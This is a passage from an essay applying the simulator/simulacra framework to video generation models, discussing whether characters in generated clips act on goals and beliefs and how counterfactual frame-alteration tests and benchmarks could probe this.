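Video can also enact some things. A clip of a woman signing a sentence in British Sign Language contains the sentence, and a clip of someone writing a proof on a whiteboard contains the proof. If two people in a clip play a legal game of chess and the camera shows every move, the game could be entered in a chess database. These acts consist of visible patterns, so reproducing the pattern reproduces the act. Video with generated sound can also enact speech, which is an audible pattern. It can only depict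 juggling, which requires balls with weight. A person speaking in a clip is therefore partly enacted and partly depicted, as is a speaker in a text who crosses the room while she talks.

Footage and text differ in how closely they follow people's thoughts, but the reasoning behind what Bereska and Gavves call the simulator hypothesis applies to both. The hypothesis is that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that created the text. To predict the next line of a quarrel, for example, it may help to model what each person wants. Similarly, to predict where a woman's hand will go in a video, it helps to model what she is reaching for.

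But video training probably does less to make the network learn such things. In a language model's text, a choice between "yes" and "no" can be a whole token and can affect most of what follows. Most of the numbers in a compressed clip concern walls, cloth and light. Getting the woman's motive wrong may add very little to the squared error if the network gets all of those right, especially if her hand moves only a short way. Peebles similarly told Sequoia Capital that video has much lower intelligence per bit than text, but that there is far more video in total, which could make up for it. So the argument from depiction supports a prediction about how well video models learn minds from a given amount of data, but it doesn't show that characters in clips belong to a different category.

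### Talking to a character

A user can interrupt a language model's story, ask one of the characters a question and get an answer. A finished video clip plays the same way whatever the viewer does, so the people in it aren't simulacra if a simulacrum has to be something one can interact with.

The reply is that this objection compares a running process with a finished product. A printed copy of the woman's conversation can't answer questions either. The sampling loop produces the answers by taking in each question as part of the text and continuing from there. The criteria also don't require that anyone can talk to a simulacrum. Nobody can talk to a rock, and a glider travels across its grid without any input after the start.

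The fair comparison is with what a user can do while the video model can still be run. Models that generate whole clips offer fairly limited interaction. A user can extend the clip with a new prompt in which somebody calls the woman's name and she turns round, but her response is delayed by one clip and she keeps very little memory of the first. OpenAI also used an editing method called SDEdit to change the style and setting of existing videos, but this produces a different clip without giving the woman a question to respond to. Interactive systems that generate a few frames at a time allow much better interaction.

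Interruption still matters as a source of evidence. A guesser in twenty questions discovers that the chatbot has no fixed object by asking questions and running the game again. A reader who doubts that a text character wants the honey can ask her, offer her jam instead, or hide the honey and see what she does, but a viewer of a clip has only what the camera showed. A video character's goals may be just as real (or unreal) as a text character's but much harder to establish.

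### Changing a frame in the middle

The most serious doubt is whether later states depend on earlier ones. Suppose a clip shows a woman at a card table who turns over a card, sees an ace and grins. In text, the model would generate the ace first and then the grin given the ace. In whole-clip diffusion, the ace and the grin take shape over the same passes, and the grin may be recognisable before the card is. It is then unclear whether she grins because of the ace or the model made the card an ace to fit her grin.

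A third possibility is that both events come from the prompt. The prompt "a woman draws an ace and grins" specifies both, so they would occur together even if neither influenced the other. A test of dependence therefore needs a prompt that mentions neither, such as "a woman turns over a card at a poker table".

One such test is to alter the middle of the clip and have the model generate the rest again. A researcher replaces the ace with a two, keeps the frames up to and including the altered ones as conditioning frames, and generates the remainder many times from different noise. A card is a good thing to alter because the earlier frames, which show only its back, are consistent with either value. (For a model like Wan2.1, altering frame 40 alone wouldn't be enough. One latent frame represents frames 38 to 41 together, so the researcher would have to change all four.)

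The test also needs two controls. The researcher has to generate the rest of the video again with the original ace, because new noise alone will change some of the character's reactions, and again with the ace and an irrelevant change, such as a green lamp in place of a yellow one. If the character grins in 43 of 50 clips with the ace, 41 of 50 with the ace and the green lamp, and 6 of 50 with a two instead of the ace, then changing the card makes a difference of 74 percentage points and changing the lamp makes a difference of 4. It would then be reasonable to say that the model makes her reaction depend on her card.

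The closest published work seems to be *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a video model's output changes when its input changes. It argues that for uses such as driving and robotics, this matters more than whether a single video looks right. When Kang and colleagues' blue ball turned into a blue square, its later state depended on its earlier colour but not on its earlier shape. So the output has to change in the right way when the input changes.

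Even from a clear positive result, we would learn less about a diffusion model than about GPT. If someone changes "ace" to "two" in the middle of a story and lets GPT continue, GPT runs the same loop that wrote the original story, so the test examines the process that made the grin follow the ace. With whole-clip diffusion, fixing the first half of the clip and generating the second uses the network differently from generating all the frames at once. The test would therefore show that the model has learned how reactions depend on cards, but not that the original grin came about that way.

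In a variant closer to the original process, the researcher keeps only the altered frames and has the model generate the frames before and after them. Some changes to the earlier frames would make sense. If the altered frames show the woman holding a glass, she should pick one up beforehand. But a card she hasn't seen shouldn't affect her face. If she looks glum from the first frame whenever the card will turn out to be a two, the model has generated a character who knows the card in advance.

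Researchers could test for foreknowledge without altering anything by generating several hundred clips from the neutral prompt and checking whether the player's expression in the first 30 frames predicts the card. Unstaged poker footage contains no such link, so a perfect model of it would show none either, regardless of the order in which it generated the frames. Acted scenes in the training data could introduce a link, because actors have read the script. A language model can also give a character foreknowledge if its prompt reveals the ending.

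If a whole-clip model passed all of these tests, I think we could say that its characters' states depend on each other in the way janus's account requires of the finished product. But there would still be no moment during generation when the earlier state existed and the later one didn't.

### Goals and beliefs

For people in clips, the remaining criterion is whether they act on goals. *SVBench* (2025) tested this by turning thirty classic psychology experiments, covering eight components of social cognition, into prompts for eight video models. A vision-language model (one that can answer questions about pictures) judged the clips. The leading proprietary systems showed what the paper calls emerging competence in understanding goals, joint attention (looking at what another person is looking at) and helpful behaviour. Even the strongest systems failed systematically when a character had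 to act on a belief, pick up a subtle cue or coordinate with several others.

The standard test for belief shows why a belief is harder to simulate than a goal. A woman puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, someone moves the ball to a box. When she comes back for it, she should look in the basket, because she doesn't know the ball was moved. A character who goes straight to the box has a goal, but she is acting on what the viewer knows rather than what she knows.

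Whole-clip attention may make this mistake easy. The patches that show the woman's hand can draw on the patches that show the ball going into the box, and also on later frames in which somebody finds it there. Peebles credits this global context with producing object permanence, but it also includes events she shouldn't know about. A language model writing the same scene has part of this problem, because the text before her return includes where the ball went, and the model must still write her as unaware of it. But it can't draw on text that comes later in the scene.

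The *SVBench* results are from 2025 and can't show what current systems do, because the leading models have changed since. They also concern only the clips. As with Veo's puzzles, a prompt rewriter could account for some of the success. An automatic judge may also miss the subtle cues being tested, although *SVBench* reports that its judge agreed strongly with human reasoning.

The prompts in such tests often name the action. If a prompt says that the woman looks in the basket, a model can show her doing so without representing why she would. *MindWorldBench* (2026) addresses this weakness by starting from an image and a character's mental state and leaving the action out of the prompt. It also uses counterfactual tests of whether the behaviour changes when the mental state does. For example, with the same picture of a man and a dog, one prompt could say that he thinks the dog is friendly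 and another that he thinks it bites. If he reaches out to the dog in one clip and backs away in the other, the belief has affected what he does.

This is much like the altered card, but the change is to the character's mind instead of a frame. It fits the criterion well because the model has to generate the action that follows from the character's desire or belief. The prompt can supply the belief itself, just as a language model's prompt can include a character's fear of dogs, because janus regards the prompt as part of what specifies a simulacrum.

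*MindWorldBench* claims to be the first benchmark of its kind for video generation, although *SVBench* had tested belief nine months earlier. It also asserts that current models lack mechanisms for representing why people act. A benchmark of finished clips can't establish this, since a model might have such a mechanism and use it badly. Behaviour is enough to meet the criterion, so a speaker in a story can meet it without having neurons. A man in a clip who reliably backs away from dogs he thinks will bite acts on his beliefs in the same thin sense as that speaker does.

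### The clumsy juggler

The simulator is kept apart from the simulacra to avoid drawing conclusions about one from the other, and the danger is just as great with video. Suppose someone types "a man juggling three balls in a park", and in the resulting clip he drops one after four throws. Plenty of men juggling in parks drop balls, and a model that has learned its footage well should generate some who do, so we can't conclude from this clip that the model is unable to generate successful juggling.

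How much the clip reveals depends on how common drops are. Suppose that 30% of real clips that fit the prompt include a drop, that a good model matches this rate, and that a model which can't depict sustained juggling produces a drop every time. Each clip with a drop then multiplies the odds that the model is incapable by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After $n$ clips, all with drops,

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

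Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to about 27% after one clip and to about 98% after five in a row. A better prompt reduces the number of clips needed. If the prompt asks for a world champion and real champions drop a ball in only 2% of clips, a single drop raises the suspicion from 10% to about 85%.

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Peebles distinguished model failure from agent failure, where the agent is the person the model is implicitly simulating. In OpenAI's basketball example, when a player missed a shot, earlier video models might make the ball jump to the hoop because the prompt had asked for a basket. In Sora 2, the ball would bounce off the backboard, and OpenAI said that many of the model's apparent mistakes looked like the player's mistakes. Peebles said that these agents came mostly from scale, not from explicit design. Neither source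 includes a count of each kind of failure.

Janus's distinction between simulator and simulacrum can be applied to errors in a generated video of someone juggling three balls. If the juggler drops a ball and it bounces and rolls away, the mistake is the juggler's, just as a wrong answer in an exam is the student's. But the model is at fault if a ball vanishes at the top of its arc or a fourth appears from nowhere, because no real juggler fails like that.

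The same caution applies when a character succeeds. Bereska and Gavves point out that a language model predicting a story will generate enemies who harm the hero, because that is how stories go, and has no stake in the hero's goals. A video model that bends the ball into the hoop is instead biased towards whatever outcome the caption suggests, and strong guidance could make this worse. The player then seems to be an excellent shot only because the model has moved the ball for him.

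Some clips will be hard to classify. If a ball passes through the juggler's fingers, he may have fumbled the catch, or the model may have let two solid objects overlap, and the frames may be too blurred to tell which happened.
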